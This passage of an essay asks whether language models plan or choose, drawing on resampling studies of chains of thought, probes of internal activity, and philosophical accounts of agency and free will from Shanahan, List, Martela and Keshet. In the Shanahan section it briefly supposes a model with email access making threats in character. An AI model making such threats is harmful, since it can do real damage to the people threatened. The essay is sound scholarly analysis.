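The experiment shows that, with random drawing, nothing before token 34 guaranteed the answer "Mia Sara", but it is weaker evidence that the model had no plan. The model could have had a plan and lost it after drawing a token that contradicted it, just as a person can forget what she was going to say after a slip of the tongue. The result also depends on the rule for picking tokens. Under greedy decoding, the answer was settled from the first word, and the resampled answers show what would have happened under random drawing. The method took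 about a million tokens per answer, so Bigelow and colleagues tested only one model on 210 questions.

### Plans and calculations

A token is a very small unit for studying reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) worked with whole sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought, and picked ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect answer, 144 sentences long on average, and had the model complete the answer 100 times from each sentence.

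They measured the importance of a sentence in two ways. The first was to interrupt the model and force it to state a final answer immediately, before and after the sentence. The second was to let it replace the sentence and continue normally. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning, and compared the resulting final answers with those it gave when the original sentence stayed in:

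importance = D[P(answer given a different sentence) ‖ P(answer given the original)]

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If the model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time with the sentence and 50 per cent without it, the importance is about 0.51. If the model answers correctly 80 per cent of the time without the sentence, the importance is about 0.04.

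In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first heading toward the answer 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. Suppose the model then writes that it will check by converting the number to decimal. An answer forced immediately after that sentence will probably still be 20, so the sentence will seem unimportant. But if the model carries out the check, it will probably find 19.

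This difference explains why sentences that did calculations mattered most when Bogdan and colleagues forced an answer, while sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered more when they let the model continue. It seems the model would have done many of the calculations anyway once it had written the plan. A planning sentence therefore functions partly as an intention in Bratman's sense, because it narrows what comes next and leaves the details for later.

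As a check, the researchers blocked the network from using a sentence and measured how much this changed its predictions for later ones. The results agreed with the resampling in 19 of the 20 answers, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The choice of problems also favoured the finding that written sentences matter, since Bogdan and colleagues had selected ten that the model might get right or wrong. They also left out the part of each answer after the point where more than 98 per cent of continuations ended the same way, which might come almost at the start on an easy problem.

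A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (2025), found that when researchers remove a sentence, the model often writes the same idea a few sentences later, so the removal seems to make no difference even if the idea is essential. *Thought Branches* therefore counts how many times one has to intervene before an idea stops coming back, and measures its importance by comparing the model's answers with those in which the idea never appears. An idea that keeps coming back can matter a great deal to the answer without any one sentence having settled it, because the rest of the text or the network's own tendencies would have produced the idea anyway.

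### Reading the answer before it appears

Resampling looks only at the network's output. Researchers with access to its internal activity can also look for signs of the answer there. They usually use a probe, a simple program trained to work out some fact, such as the final answer, from the numbers inside the network at a given token. As *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains, an accurate probe is evidence that the network holds this information in an easily accessible form, but the network may not use it.

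*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews evidence that a model often does a decisive part of its computation internally before the result appears in the text. In some studies, researchers could use a probe to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing the relevant reasoning, and could stop the model early with little or no loss of accuracy. Some models can also reason through a series of internal states without writing words, and they do better that way on certain problems that require exploring several paths. A model may therefore compare options without writing the comparison down.

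If stopping a chain of thought early doesn't make the answer worse, the remaining text wasn't helping to determine the answer. This fits the finding that chains of thought reach a point after which nearly every continuation gives the same answer, but it doesn't show that the earlier text had no effect.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe using only the first step of reasoning scored a successful attempt above a failed one 78.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Using the whole chain of thought hardly improved this result. In the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the scores of successful and failed attempts differed most at the first step, but in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the reasoning went on.

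*Hidden Error Awareness* interprets the pattern in the smaller model as a sign of early commitment to a flawed line of reasoning. However, the probe predicts whether the answer will be right, not what it will be. Similarly, a teacher may be able to tell from a student's first line that the answer will be wrong before the student has reached one. The probe might also succeed partly by recognising hard questions. The paper itself calls the signal diagnostic, not causal, meaning that it helps an observer predict the failure but doesn't produce it.

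In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), models could ask a teacher a question. Before a model received the reply, a probe predicted how often it would then succeed. The probe did best when it had the network's activity from both before and after the model wrote its question. Writing the question had evidently changed something relevant to the result, which counts against the idea that the text only reports work already done.

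*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes copying a model's internal activity at a single token of a chain of thought into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. This recovered the answer for 17 per cent of the tokens in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 28 per cent in a Qwen model with 7 billion. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the copied activity changed what the model wrote. For most tokens, however, the activity at that token alone was not enough to produce the answer.

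*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) is the most direct challenge to early decoding. Just before a model writes a name, its internal activity must contain the information needed to write it, so a probe that seems to detect the final answer may only be detecting the next word. In these experiments, a probe did no better than guessing 16 tokens before the model first wrote the final answer in its conclusion, but was right 85.7 per cent of the time one token before. When the model was about to mention a candidate partway through its reasoning, probes identified that candidate far more accurately than the eventual answer.

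Gavenas and colleagues had a similar problem with the readiness potential, which seemed to reflect a conscious intention only when they included people who were already about to move. But *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* did not find the same result in every case. With a different model and task, the final answer was the easier one to read. The paper also does not rule out that internal activity can contain information about a decision.

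Resampling sets a limit on what any probe could find. Suppose that, from a certain point, half of the random continuations end in 19 and half in 20. The difference comes from later draws, so no probe at that point can predict the ending correctly more than half the time. A probe can still do well across many questions if some nearly always lead to success and others to failure. Greedy decoding has no such limit, because the text so far already fixes the answer. The strongest evidence that an answer was settled early would therefore be a probe detecting it at a point from which nearly every continuation reaches it.

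### A character that has not been picked

Even if a model does settle some matters as it writes, philosophers disagree about whether it would be an agent choosing among its own options. Shanahan and colleagues think it is more accurate to say that the model plays a role. On their view, a language model in a conversation resembles an improvising actor who hasn't decided which character she is playing. Many characters are consistent with what she has said so far, and each new line rules some of them out. They call this set of characters a superposition, meaning a probability distribution rather than anything quantum-mechanical.

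Shanahan and colleagues give the example of twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A model playing the first part can answer consistently without having picked an object, then name one that fits when the guesser gives up. If the guesser then asks it to regenerate its last reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. They argue that this couldn't happen if the model had really thought of an object at the start.

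The test can show that the model had not yet picked an object, but it cannot show that the model had. With greedy decoding, the model would name the same object every time, even if it had not picked one until the end. Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a model could write down an object where the guesser cannot see it. Its later answers could then depend on that note, as a person's would depend on the object she had picked. Models that reason in private before replying can write such a note in their reasoning, so the comparison with improvisation may fit them less well than the models of 2023.

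Shanahan and colleagues hold that full agency requires acting for oneself, with beliefs and goals of one's own. On their view, a character played by the model can appear to have these, but the underlying model has none, not even simulated ones. The options in the dinner conversation would belong to the character of a helpful adviser, roughly as Hamlet's options belong to Hamlet. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction matters less once the model can send emails, because a threat made in character can do as much harm as a real one.

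### Possibility at a coarser level

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, reaches a more favourable view by asking for less. On his account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- it has alternative courses of action to choose from; and
- its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

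List thinks a system running a deterministic algorithm can meet the second condition, because what is possible depends on the level of description. The machine running the dinner model could be in either of two exact states, differing perhaps in its random-number generator, where one leads to "red" and the other to "white". Both states fit the coarser description of a model working out which wine to recommend, so both recommendations are possible at that level, even though each exact state allows only one. List holds that the coarser level is the right one for questions about agency, for people as well as for machines.

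This seems too easy to satisfy by itself. A full description of how someone throws a die fixes the result, while a coarse one leaves six possibilities, yet nobody thinks the die has options. List can answer that the die fails his first condition, since no one explains its behaviour by its goals. But then the first condition mostly determines whether a system has options. List says as much when he argues that anyone who explains what a system does by its goals must already assume that it had alternatives.

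He therefore follows Dennett in asking whether treating the system as an agent explains it better than any other approach. He thinks a chess computer fails this test because a rule that takes each position to the next describes it equally well. Treating a system as an agent becomes worthwhile when it is too complex for that kind of explanation. He doesn't rule out chatbots for acting only when someone prompts them, and compares them to hibernating animals. He doesn't require consciousness either, and he thinks moral responsibility takes more than free will.

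List's test depends partly on what people can explain. If researchers learned to explain a model's answers in detail from its internal activity, the model might lose its free will without having changed. List can reply that a good explanation in terms of goals is evidence of a real capacity, and that such explanations of human choices remain useful however much neuroscientists discover. He mentions the objection that language models' inconsistent answers may not reflect any stable beliefs, and cites Levinstein and Herrmann's view that this is largely an empirical matter. Incompatibilists such as Steward will object that alternatives were never open if a more detailed description rules them out.

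Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, applies the same three conditions and draws a firmer conclusion. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he claims that generative AI meets all three. His two examples are agents built on language models. A summary by Ethical Psychology (2025) identifies them as Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary autonomous drone. Martela says they have "functional free will", which doesn't include the power to alter chains of physical causes.

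Voyager is a better example than the drone, which is hypothetical. When Voyager mines iron to make a tool, its options are whole courses of action, and its goal of making the tool explains which one it takes. The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for a single token play no part in that explanation. If the argument succeeds, it shows that the complete system, including its memory and the program that carries out its plans, has functional free will, but not that a language model that has only been asked about wine does.

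### Why some deny that models choose

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible because nothing they write is a commitment of their own. A commitment, for Keshet, requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker. A person who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" is mistaken if there is no dog, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has only malfunctioned, because its reading has meaning only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks a model's sentences are like the thermometer's reading. He adds that the model cannot regard them as its own and stand by them or take them back.

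Keshet is right that random drawing adds nothing to agency. A draw that produces "white" four times in ten makes the answer more variable, but it doesn't make white wine something the model chose. Since Keshet also accepts that a determined action can be free if the agent acts for reasons and owns what she does, he disagrees with List about the model, not about determinism.

Keshet extends the argument to chains of thought. A model may write several solutions and pick the most frequent, but he regards this as statistical selection because the model doesn't recognise the solutions as competing reasons. This part is less convincing, because describing a network as computing probabilities doesn't rule out that it also responds to reasons, just as describing a person's neurons doesn't rule out that the person does. He also describes training as only learning to predict existing text, which leaves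 out reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Bogdan and colleagues found that replacing a planning sentence can change the answer, which is some evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. But this doesn't show that the reasoning means anything to the model, and it is hard to think of a resampling experiment that could.

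Other critics use different standards. *Position* (2025) urges researchers to stop treating language-model agents as normal agents, and argues that they appear to meet many of the usual criteria but struggle to meet any of them. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, proposes that something is an agent if things can be "up to" it, and questions whether language models qualify. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List directly, and cites a study in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed that the robots were conscious. The study is evidence about the ordinary concept of free will, which List's deliberately undemanding definition need not match.

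Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees, rather than drawing a single dividing line. These capacities include representing the available behaviours, assigning an expected value to each, choosing one on that basis, planning over time and learning from the results. A sponge larva that swims towards light has a little agency, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Chai and Railton think language models can support some reasoning about "what if" questions, but that this reasoning is still fairly shallow.

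By their standard, probabilities of 0.6 for "red" and 0.4 for "white" would not count as a valuation of the two options, because a probable word need not be a good recommendation. A model that wrote out how each wine would suit the guests' food would come closer to valuing them. How much closer would depend on whether replacing the sentence about the fish changed its recommendation.
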